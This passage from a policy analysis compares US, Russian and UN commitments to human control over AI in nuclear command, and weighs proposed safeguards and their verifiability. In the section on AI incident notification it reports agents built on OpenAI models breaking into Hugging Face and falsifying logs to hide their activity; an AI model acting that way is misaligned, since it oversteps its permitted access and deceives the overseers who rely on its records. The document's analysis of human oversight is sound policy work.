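| US-British-French paper, August 2022 | "Human control and involvement" | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" | The same actions, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
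| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Section 1638 | "Positive human actions" | Execution of the president's decisions |
| Russian comment to the UN on military AI | "Human control" as "an important constraint" | The operation of weapons and equipment that use AI |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment in "a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| US national report, 2026 | A human "in the loop" | Informing and executing the president's decisions |

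### "Informing and executing"

The 2022 texts cover more than the decision itself. "Informing" includes the warning and briefing that come before it, and "executing" includes the transmission of the order and the work of the launch crews. The word "critical" narrows the promise again, and each government can judge for itself which actions are critical. Using software to tell the president that missiles are on their way must be critical, but using it to predict when a radio will fail probably isn't.

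The Trump administration repeated the pledge in its 2026 national report on implementing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it left out "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read strictly, the new wording is broader than the 2022 pledge because it is no longer limited to critical actions, but a loose reading makes it narrower, since one person anywhere between the sensors and the president would be enough. The administration may only have meant to shorten the sentence.

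Congress chose a narrower rule in Section 1638, which made it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions when the military executes a president's decision. A positive action is something a person must do, such as turning a key, before a weapon fires. A system that launches missiles unless an officer objects would break this principle. But the principle does not cover warning or advice, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

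The statute is harder to drop, because a president can replace a posture review at will but needs Congress to repeal a law. Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, warned that pledges like the one made in 2022 depend on time and circumstance, and imagined Washington abandoning its own once rivals had automated their forces. The Arms Control Association notes that the Biden administration restated the pledge in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security. The Trump administration has so far kept it, despite wanting to change other parts of nuclear policy.

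Biden and Xi agreed on less in November 2024. They affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not mention how a leader is informed or how forces carry out the order. The United States may have had to accept the narrower wording to get a joint statement with China.

### Russia's statements

Earlier in 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had said Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", Thubron reports in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control their nuclear weapons*, citing Reuters. Dean called human control an extremely important norm and wanted all five recognised nuclear powers to adopt it.

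Russia made its nearest equivalent in its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary on the report, calls it the first such Russian statement that its writer knows of. Russia recalls that under its published doctrine the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It promises decisive human involvement and judgment, including strict control by the highest military and political leaders, and describes this approach as "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. Such progress presumably includes AI, though the passage does not mention it.

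The Arms Control Association's translation has "strict oversight" by the leadership, while the one in *Messages from Moscow* has "strict control". The difference matters because leaders who control a system can decide what it does, while oversight may only mean supervising it. The Russian word is probably *kontrol*, which can mean either, so the English wording is weak evidence of which was meant.

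"Decisive" sets a high standard because it means that a person's judgment must settle the outcome, but Russia does not specify at which stages. "The field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from early warning to maintenance, or it could mean little more than the president giving the order.

In its earlier comment, on military AI in general, Russia described human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. Russia submitted the comment in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239, which encouraged states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI. According to the United Nations, only Russia and North Korea voted against the draft resolution when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it in 2024. The Arms Control Association dates the comment to December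 2024, but the Assembly did not adopt the resolution until 24 December, so Russia probably replied later.

### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

In the same comment, Russia listed several ways to exercise human control but opposed the use of these expressions in international agreements:

- "meaningful human control";
- "forms and degree of human involvement";
- "context-appropriate human control and judgement";
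- "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability".

Russia's stated reason is that international law does not clearly define them. This is a reasonable objection to a binding agreement. Two governments could both promise "meaningful" control and then disagree about whether an officer with 30 seconds to check a warning exercises it. Either could accuse the other of a violation without being able to prove it.

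However, negotiators can define a term in the agreement that uses it, as they did with "deployed" weapons in New START. Russia's objection is therefore a better argument for careful drafting than for leaving the terms out. It is also weaker for the last group of terms, which describe the software rather than the person. Engineers can measure how often a program makes mistakes, which is part of its reliability. They can also check whether someone can reconstruct from its records how it reached a result, which is traceability. An agreement that left out all these properties could require a person in the chain without setting any standard for the software that person relied on.

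Russia may also want to keep its military options open. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person, ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise of more talks over the next two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. It attributes US and Russian resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, blames Russia in particular for the weak result. The talks were not about nuclear command, but delegations there argue over many of the same terms.

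Russia's 2026 promise contains the words "involvement" and "judgment", which also appear in the expressions it opposes. This is consistent with its objection, which was to their use in international agreements, whereas Russia alone interprets its national report. The similarity to American wording is not evidence that Russia has accepted an American definition.

### The General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command

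On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states made three main requests, to apply until nuclear weapons are eliminated:

1. They demanded that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI.
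2. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".
3. They called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in disarmament forums.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states, despite the word "demands". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or opposed the text. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

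Britain, France and the United States voted against the General Assembly resolution, even though it cited their own promises with approval. Its preamble noted the Biden-Xi statement and the French and British commitment, and urged others to make similar declarations. There was no Russian statement to cite at the time.

The American delegation did not mention Mexico's text when it explained its votes on nuclear resolutions on 3 November. It referred to a joint explanation that France had delivered for the three allies, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The American objection that commentators usually quote concerns the wider resolution on military AI, which Washington supported in 2024 and opposed in 2025. The delegation said that this resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime". It also called any attempt to settle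 AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) treats the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. That is plausible for the United States, but it does not explain why Britain and France voted no, since neither opposed the wider resolution. The three allies probably also objected to something in the nuclear text. Their 2022 promise covers actions critical to a decision, whereas the Assembly demanded human control over entire command systems and invited governments to report on how they ensured it. The allies may not have wanted to discuss those systems publicly.

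Russia opposed both resolutions. Its complaint about undefined terms would also apply to Mexico's text, because the Assembly did not define "human control and oversight". Some supporters also found the text imprecise. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the drafters had not considered what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field. It also wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway.

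The votes suggest that neither Washington nor Moscow wants the General Assembly to write the rule on human control. They are poor evidence that either wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, since both have promised to leave that decision to humans.

The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. In the First Committee that October, India said AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. It is unclear whether a second resolution has followed.

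### The 2026 review conference

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 looked like a better place to agree on wording. Russia had just made its statement, and *Messages from Moscow* identified a possible area of agreement. Brazil and two groups of mainly non-nuclear states, the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition, had called for commitments on human control in their own papers.

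The conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third failure in a row. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, withheld the draft because governments could not resolve their differences over Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). So the failure is not evidence that governments rejected a line on human control, but it left the American and Russian promises as separate national statements.

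Neither government focused its diplomacy there on AI. In a speech for the United States (2026) on 1 May, Christopher Yeaw mentioned the new national report but not AI or human control. Russia had made clear in its report that it would not pursue risk reduction through the group of five, where Dean had wanted a joint commitment.

### Three test cases

The promises look similar but differ when applied to particular uses of software. The table gives the most natural reading of each text, although the governments that made the promises might disagree.

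| Text | Software classifies a launch and a leader decides | Software drafts the options | A system launches after leaders are presumed dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pledges, 2022 and 2026 | Allowed with a person in the loop for the warning | Allowed with a person in the loop for the drafting | Ruled out if no person acts |
| Section 1638 | Not covered by the human-action principle | Not covered by the human-action principle | Ruled out if no person acts |
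| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear if a leader approved it in advance |
| Russian report, 2026 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear if a leader approved it in advance |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Allowed under human control and oversight | Allowed under human control and oversight | Ruled out if the system starts the decision itself |

Suppose a machine-learning program analyses satellite data and reports an attack with 90 per cent confidence. If the report went straight to the president, the United States would break its promise to keep a human in the loop when informing the president's decision. Adding a duty officer to pass the report on would satisfy the wording of the promise. But the Arms Control Association notes that, as well as making the launch decision, humans in the loop have traditionally verified and analysed information from command systems and dealt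 with technical problems. An officer who sees only the program's score and has a minute to pass it on could not do this work.

Russia could say that its president's judgment was decisive because he was free to ignore the program's score. That freedom would mean little if he had no independent way to check the score. Explainability would help a leader question such a score, but it is one of the standards Russia does not want in international agreements.

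**Software drafts the options.** If a language model proposes three strikes and a president chooses one, a human has controlled the decision under the Biden-Xi wording. But the model has still shaped the decision, because the president may not know about an option it left out, such as waiting. The American promise gives more protection because the list informs the decision, so a person must be involved in preparing it. A planner with weeks to review the list could notice the omission, but might miss it with only five minutes.

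US officials previewed a new Nuclear Strategy Review in August 2026, and the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said he wanted "credible, rational nuclear options" for limited use, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). More options would mean more planning work, and staff might want to give some of it to software. Neither country's pledge, as worded, would require them to tell the president that they had used software.

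**A system launches after leaders are presumed dead.** Suppose a president switches on a system that will fire automatically if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The president decided before knowing whether there would be an attack or who was responsible. The American texts rule this out because a person must also take part in executing the decision. Section 1638 is the clearest because it requires a positive human action. Under the other two governmental texts, a state could argue that switching on the system was the human decision. *Decisive* judgment should mean more than that, but Russia has not defined it.

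Perimeter is a harder case if, as Greene describes it, a designated official must launch the missiles when the leaders do not respond. A simple ban on autonomous launch would not cover it, because a human would be in the loop. Russia has stated in a report that its president makes the decision and that its highest leaders exercise strict control. The same report, in defending Russia's deployment of nuclear weapons in Belarus, describes control over them as "centralized in all cases and on a permanent basis". A surviving duty officer with launch authority does not easily fit that description, unless Moscow treats the president's earlier activation of the system as the decision.

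### What the two countries share, and where they differ

The United States and Russia agree that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and each names its president as that person. Both repeated this in 2026, when they had no arms control treaty in force and no formal nuclear dialogue. However, they voted against the UN General Assembly's version of this commitment, and neither has published a test for whether it has kept its own promise.

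The American and Russian promises differ most over the minutes before and after the president's decision. The United States has promised human involvement in informing the president and in carrying out his orders, and Congress has written part of the second promise into law. Russia's promise is broader but less specific, so Russia could claim to have kept it under almost any arrangement in which the president had the last word. The most dangerous case is a mistaken warning that a leader believes. The American promise at least requires a person to be involved in informing the president, but it does not require that person to have the time or information to notice the mistake.

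The United States has also been more willing to make its promise jointly, as it did with Britain and France in 2022 and with China in 2024. Russia has spoken only for itself and objects to many of the terms other states would use to make such promises more precise. A joint statement about who decides would therefore require little of either government. Agreeing on a definition of human control over early warning would be harder, because the United States would have to explain what "in the loop" means in practice and Russia would have to accept the kind of detail it has so far rejected.

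## Which agreements could reduce the risks from AI?

The United States and Russia have no agreement on AI in nuclear command. Experts have suggested several measures that could go into one. Some had AI in mind, but others were writing about hackers, satellites or false alarms, and their ideas apply to AI only by inference.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on human control | A machine starts a nuclear war | Made by the proposers |
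| List of permitted and forbidden tasks | Faulty software shapes a leader's choice | Made by the proposers |
| Ban on launch without a person's authorisation | Automatic launch; a weapon that loses contact | Made by the proposers, but inferred for nuclear-armed drones |
| No cyber operations against command and warning | Tampering with data or software | Made in a 2023 proposal, inferred for the 2021 one |
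| Keep-out zones around satellites | Loss of warning data; a misread approach | Inferred |
| Shared warning data | False alarms | Inferred |
| Notification of AI incidents | An accident looks like an attack | Made for the US and China, inferred for the US and Russia |
| National "fail-safe" reviews | Undiscovered faults | Made by the proposers |

### A joint statement and a list of tasks

The least demanding measure is a joint statement that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. Washington invited Moscow to match such a commitment in 2024. The agreement between Biden and Xi later that year is a model for the content. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, quote the White House as saying that the two leaders also stressed the need to consider the risks carefully. The form could follow the statement by Biden and Putin that the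 White House published in June 2021, which reaffirmed one principle and left the details to a dialogue.

Such a statement would not affect warnings or briefings. Both governments have already made the promise separately, so critics could also say that a joint text adds nothing, but it would make it easier to ask questions. If an American official asks about Perimeter today, Moscow can treat the question as an attempt to gather intelligence. Under a joint statement, the official would be asking about a shared commitment.

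A joint text would also be harder to change quietly. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included human control over nuclear decisions, but the current version does not.

Kimball considers a promise about the final decision insufficient. In the same speech, given in Italy in July 2026, he asked nuclear-armed states to accept more specific rules, either in a binding agreement or through coordinated action:

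- Command systems should contain "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use unless a person approves it.
- AI that assists early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority.
- Planners should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun.
- Governments should report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command.

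In 2024, Klare and Liang proposed a similar separation for the Arms Control Association. A person would have to carry the result from the warning system to the system that authorises nuclear use, so a software fault in the first could not spread directly to the second. The separation would protect much less well against a convincing false warning, because the person might believe it and pass it on.

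A military may object that a firebreak could also fail and block a genuine order. Nuclear forces must be ready to carry out leaders' orders as well as secure against unintended use. The objection is strong if the firebreak runs on complicated software, but weaker if no cable connects the two systems and an officer must type in the message.

A list of tasks could suit Russia better than a general standard. Russia opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law does not clearly define it. A rule that no program may transmit a launch order would not depend on an undefined term like "meaningful". Intermediate cases are harder, such as software that ranks satellite images for an analyst. Negotiators could allow it on the condition that the analyst also sees the original images, although none of these proposals is that detailed. They would also have to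 decide whether old rule-based programs count as AI.

Even a good list for nuclear command would not cover language models used elsewhere in government, such as in intelligence reports that reach the president.

### Launches without a person, and weapons without a crew

Kimball's rule against nuclear use without human approval would forbid a system that fires by itself, but not Perimeter if a duty officer makes the last decision. To cover that case, the two countries would have to agree on who may give the approval and how recently it must have been given. Russia would probably resist, because Perimeter is meant to work when the people who would normally give approval are dead.

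Uncrewed carriers raise a different problem, because a state could send out a nuclear torpedo such as Poseidon and decide later whether to attack. At an illustrative speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would take 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres. A ban that required authorisation only at departure would allow the torpedo's software to decide whether to attack during those 50 hours.

Klare and Liang want binding rules that require autonomous weapons in general to shut down automatically if they lose radio contact with their controllers, because such a weapon might accidentally strike another country's nuclear forces. If the rule also applied to nuclear-armed drones, a drone that lost its signal would end its mission.

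The main objection is that an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming it, and radio also barely penetrates seawater. Both governments could avoid these problems by not putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can wait or turn back. Neither would lose its ability to retaliate, since both have missiles on crewed submarines. But Russia would have to give up a weapon for which it has already built a submarine, while the United States would give up only the option of flying nuclear-armed B-21 bombers without a crew, which it may not want anyway.

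### A pledge not to attack command and warning systems

Participants in the CSIS dialogue of 2020 suggested a code of conduct or joint statement prohibiting cyberattacks on nuclear command and early warning. They wanted to keep this subject separate from ordinary hacking and espionage, on which agreement was less likely. They did not connect the pledge with AI, but it would prohibit hacking into a warning system to alter a machine-learning program.

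A second group of experts worked out the idea in more detail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, convened it together with Moscow's Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies, according to NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue*. The group met online in 2020 and 2021. Its recommendations appeared in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), though taking part did not commit anyone to all of them. In this version, the two governments would:

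1. define which systems serve nuclear forces, which serve conventional forces and which serve both;
2. stay out of each other's nuclear command and warning networks, even for spying;
3. refuse to help anyone else break into them;
4. require the official who can order nuclear use to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent.

The reason for the ban on spying is that a victim who discovers foreign code cannot easily tell whether it is meant to copy data or to disable the system later. The dangers NTI lists include an attacker poisoning the information that leaders receive or altering machine-learning applications used to support decisions.

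The approval rule would also limit the use of AI agents, although the experts did not spell this out. If only a president may approve such an operation, no commander could let an AI agent choose its own path through a foreign network that might lead to nuclear systems.

A pledge of this kind would not bind criminals or third countries, and the victim of their attacks might blame Washington or Moscow. It would also still allow deception that requires no break-in, such as decoys built to fool an image classifier.

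Intelligence agencies would object that a ban on intruding into nuclear command systems would deprive them of valuable information. The experts replied that this information is unlikely to be decisive. That is doubtful in a crisis, when evidence that the other side has not prepared a launch might persuade a president to wait. A narrower ban on altering or disabling systems would still allow spying, but the victim would have to guess whether an intruder meant to spy or to sabotage.

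Some Americans in the CSIS group feared that Russia would use cyberattacks at the start of a war to take away its opponent's advantage. A political promise would not stop a government that had decided to do this, but it could make dangerous intrusions less common in peacetime, when the discovery of one is most likely to be misunderstood.

NTI's experts also wanted both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage nuclear command or warning. The exception might deter such attacks, but AI makes it riskier. If a complex AI program failed in a crisis, the country using it might mistake the malfunction for sabotage and decide that the exception applied.

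### Keep-out zones for satellites

An early-warning system also needs working satellites. Acton and colleagues proposed that the United States, Russia and China promise to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's in geostationary and Molniya orbits, which are useful for watching missile fields and relaying orders. A satellite in a geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator, and one in a Molniya orbit spends most of its time high above the northern hemisphere.

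A country could move a satellite through another's zone if it gave 24 hours' notice, stayed at least 250 kilometres away and sent only one at a time. Each year the three countries would exchange confidential lists of the satellites they wanted to protect.

The zones would give a satellite's owner time to respond to an attack, although they would not prevent one. In geostationary orbit, an approaching satellite that was conserving fuel would need about a day to travel from the edge of a zone to its centre. It could do so in six hours by burning as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. The owner of the satellite at the centre would therefore want to check its surroundings every two or three hours. Acton and colleagues believed that the United States could probably do this already but were unsure whether Russia and China could. Establishing the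 zones in January 2021 would have required moving only seven satellites.

The proposal for keep-out zones around satellites was meant to prevent misunderstandings and did not discuss AI. The zones are relevant to AI because warning software depends on its sensors. If an American infrared satellite failed shortly after a Russian one had come close, the software would have only radar data to work with, and officers would have reason to suspect an attack. Satellites that steer themselves could also approach one another without anyone intending a threat, and the zones would give their programmers a definite distance to keep.

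Keep-out zones would not protect satellites in low orbits, and they would not protect any satellite from jamming, hacking or a missile fired from the ground. The main political objection is that Russia and China appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites. US forces depend on satellites more heavily than Russian and Chinese forces do. Acton and colleagues answer that this difference is shrinking. Russia plans to be able to launch its missiles while under attack and is rebuilding its warning satellites, so it also has satellites of its own to protect.

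### Sharing warning data

On 4 June 2000 the American and Russian presidents signed a memorandum for a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work together around the clock and exchange data from their missile-launch warning systems. It would have been the two countries' first permanent joint military operation. NTI recounts that the two sides worked on it for more than a decade without opening it. They could not agree on tax and legal liability, and Russia became increasingly worried about American missile defences. An attempt to revive the plan in 2009 also failed.

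NTI's experts suggested a virtual centre, which would need no building in Moscow and could later include China or NATO. The two countries could start more simply by combining official and public notices of missile tests and space launches in one list, which officers could check when a sensor detected something.

The value of such a list depends on what causes false alarms. In the earlier illustration, a warning system produced 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose that half of the false alarms came from space launches and missile tests. A complete list would let officers dismiss those 500, leaving about 600 alarms that needed urgent attention. The list might be particularly useful for a machine-learning system, because a new type of commercial rocket may not resemble anything in its training data. NTI did not make this connection, but it argued that cyberattacks on warning systems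 had strengthened the case for a centre.

Data from the other side would help less if no launch had caused the alarm. Suppose an American system reports Russian missiles and Russia's data show no launch. Russia would send the same data during an attack if it could falsify them. If it could always do so, the chance that the alarm was real would remain 9 per cent. If it could do so only half the time, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Raw data sent continuously from several sensors would be harder to fake than a message saying that all is well, but they would also reveal more about what those sensors can do.

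A shared feed would create another way to insert false data into a warning system. Both countries would therefore be wise to keep it out of the software that produces their own assessment and show it to officers separately.

### Notification of AI incidents

The newest precedent is the communication channel for AI incidents that the White House announced on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments describe the channel almost identically, except that the US uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where China uses "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

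Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He spoke about AI in general and did not mention nuclear command.

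Neither the US nor China had said by mid-November who would staff their planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both countries must first require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share with each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

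The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres and a separate hotline for cyber incidents, but no agreement to report problems with AI. NTI's experts wanted governments to use the cyber hotline within hours of any suspicious activity in nuclear systems and to settle in advance what information they would share. Extending this to AI is an inference from their proposal, but officials could use the existing channels and would mainly have to agree on a message format and a list of incidents.

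The list might include incidents like a recent one reported by VOA, in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If such agents reached a Russian network that supported nuclear forces, Moscow could easily mistake them for a covert American operation. An early message from Washington might prevent that if the company had told the government.

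A warning on these channels would often come too late for a false missile alarm, which leaders may have to judge in minutes. NTI also notes that the risk reduction centres would probably not keep leaders connected during a nuclear attack, because the links were not built to survive one. The channels are better suited to slower problems, such as a stray drone or a newly discovered intrusion.

Governments may also be reluctant to report a fault that an enemy could exploit, and a dishonest government could report an "accident" to cover an attack. Governments could begin by reporting incidents whose effects the other country can already see, which would reveal less. The recipient would still have to check each report against its own evidence.

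American and Russian diplomats have both supported a related agreement on cyber incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea accord, under which the two navies tell each other about certain activities. NTI's experts propose that the two countries use it to give notice of cyber exercises. It could naturally be extended to large tests of autonomous weapons, and the dialogue promised in Shenzhen would be one place to raise this.

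### Fail-safe reviews

Each government can also look for dangerous faults in its own systems without waiting for the other. In a nuclear fail-safe review, officials examine weapons, warning systems and communications for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to nuclear use, and fix what they find. The US Congress required such a review in its defence legislation for fiscal 2022.

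In February 2026 five organisations, including NTI and a Chinese think tank, urged every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their appeal, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), links these safeguards directly to the use of AI in warning systems, threat assessments and decisions. It points out that they need no negotiation, treaty or verification. It also asks the five recognised nuclear powers for a joint statement of support around the 2026 NPT review conference.

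For AI, a review could test whether officers notice when a program is wrong and whether they can still work when it is off. The signatories do not prescribe such tests. Reviewers could also ask whether a new function is necessary. Klare and Liang recommend that the United States keep the human checks in its old command system as it modernises, and leave out extra software that could fail in new ways.

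A secret review may make an accident less likely, but because a rival can't see it, it gives Moscow no reason to trust American systems and Washington no reason to trust Russian ones. Publishing the questions and a general account of the method, but not the faults, would help with this. The review also depends on officials being willing to criticise programs that their own institution has paid for. Including independent reviewers with security clearances would help with that.

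Russian interest in the appeal is hard to judge. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats*, an earlier statement from the same circle of former officials and experts, names former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov among the leaders of the effort. But no Russian organisation sponsored the 2026 appeal, and the only signatory listed under Russia is an independent researcher also listed under Greece.

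### Do ordinary limits help?

A cap on warheads may reduce the fear that AI will help an enemy find and destroy a country's nuclear forces, even though the cap does not restrict software. How much the cap helps depends on how well the attacker can track mobile launchers.

Suppose one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. An attacker who knows only that a launcher is somewhere in a circle of radius *R* kilometres needs roughly (*R*/3)² warheads to cover the circle, ignoring gaps and overlaps.

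| Radius of uncertainty | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 44 | 4,400 |
| 10 km | 11 | 1,100 |
| 3 km | 1 | 100 |

Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the attack in the first row would be impossible, and the attack in the second would use most of the force. The attack in the last row would leave 1,450 warheads for other targets. A warhead limit therefore protects mobile launchers well while tracking is poor, but much less once AI has made tracking precise. The table's numbers are illustrative, but the relationship holds for other values.

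Cutting the wrong weapons can even make the problem worse. In the earlier example, an attack on 100 launchers had a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of them. That chance would rise to 8 per cent with 50 launchers and 36 per cent with 20. Negotiators who worry about AI should therefore prefer cuts in multiple-warhead missiles in silos to cuts in mobile launchers and submarines.

Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their strategic launchers at present numbers, which he puts at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China and 96 for Britain and France combined. He expects a freeze to reduce tension and so make talks on nuclear risks, including AI, more likely to succeed. This is plausible, but New START was in force for many years without leading to such talks.

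Planning to fire less quickly would help more directly. In his September 2026 editorial, Kimball urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation to reduce the risk of miscalculation. If a president expected to wait for confirmed explosions, a false warning from a program would be much less likely to cause a launch, whatever the program's error rate. Defenders of prompt launch reply that a country that waits could lose its silo-based missiles. This loss would be less serious for the United States, which has many warheads on submarines, than for a country that trusts its submarines less. A promise to wait is also hard to verify, because the missiles look the same either way.

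### The case against AI terms

Sceptics have a good argument about timing, because the United States and Russia have not managed to begin talks even on missiles, which they know how to count. Adding AI could overload the agenda. Acton and colleagues proposed a narrow successor to New START to avoid that problem. Kimball, who favours rules on AI, acknowledges that one series of international conferences on military AI has covered too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons.

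This argument supports separate talks more than it supports having no talks. A statement on human control or a list of incidents does not need to be in the same agreement as missile limits, and fail-safe reviews require no negotiation. However, senior officials have limited attention, and a government that wanted to avoid discussing missiles could point to friendly meetings about AI as progress.

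The second objection is that a badly written rule could prohibit software that prevents accidents. A ban on all AI in early warning would exclude programs that could recognise a training tape or distinguish rockets from harmless heat sources more reliably. It would also interfere with existing work. According to Kimball, Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse vast amounts of data.

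Kimball's proposals partly avoid this problem, because he would allow warning software but disconnect it from launch authority. His rule on targets is stricter and, read literally, could stop planners from using AI to discover that a conventional command post on their target list also controlled nuclear missiles. Negotiators could permit software that only raises doubts about a target or a warning, and forbid software that recommends an attack. Officers might still rely too much on the permitted software and treat the absence of a doubt as approval.

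A government that hopes to win a race in AI will also be wary of rules that might slow it down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA reports his view that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. The measures discussed here would limit only what a country's models may do near nuclear weapons, not how capable they become, but generals who expect faster decisions to win wars may not accept that distinction.

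Some arrangements are still possible despite competition, since the United States agreed to the incident channel with China less than a year after voting against the UN's text on nuclear command. It has no comparable arrangement with Russia.

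## Could a promise about AI in nuclear command be verified?

Most measures that experts have proposed for AI in nuclear command would require one country to trust another's claims about its software. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin concludes that any international limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He is right about most limits on what software may do. A promise that a person must act before a launch is a partial exception, because it involves people, keys and cables, which leave evidence that software does not.

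### Why methods for counting missiles do not carry over

Satellites cannot observe software development the way they can observe silo construction. According to Lin, even inspectors inside a command post could not tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise the purpose of that code.

Missile inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned SS-20 missile from an SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts from rival countries could read the same detector and reach the same answer. AI has no comparable test. Some researchers try to work out what a model has learned by studying its internal numbers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge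 that these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Software is also easy to copy and change. Inspectors who watch a country destroy a missile know it has one fewer, but they can't tell from watching it delete a program whether another copy exists elsewhere. In *AI Verification*, a brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) warns that a government could alter a system as soon as the inspectors had left. He adopts a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who wanted verification to catch a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Occasional inspections can meet that standard for warheads, because loading hundreds of extra ones onto submarines and ICBMs takes months or years, but a changed program could become militarily significant within minutes.

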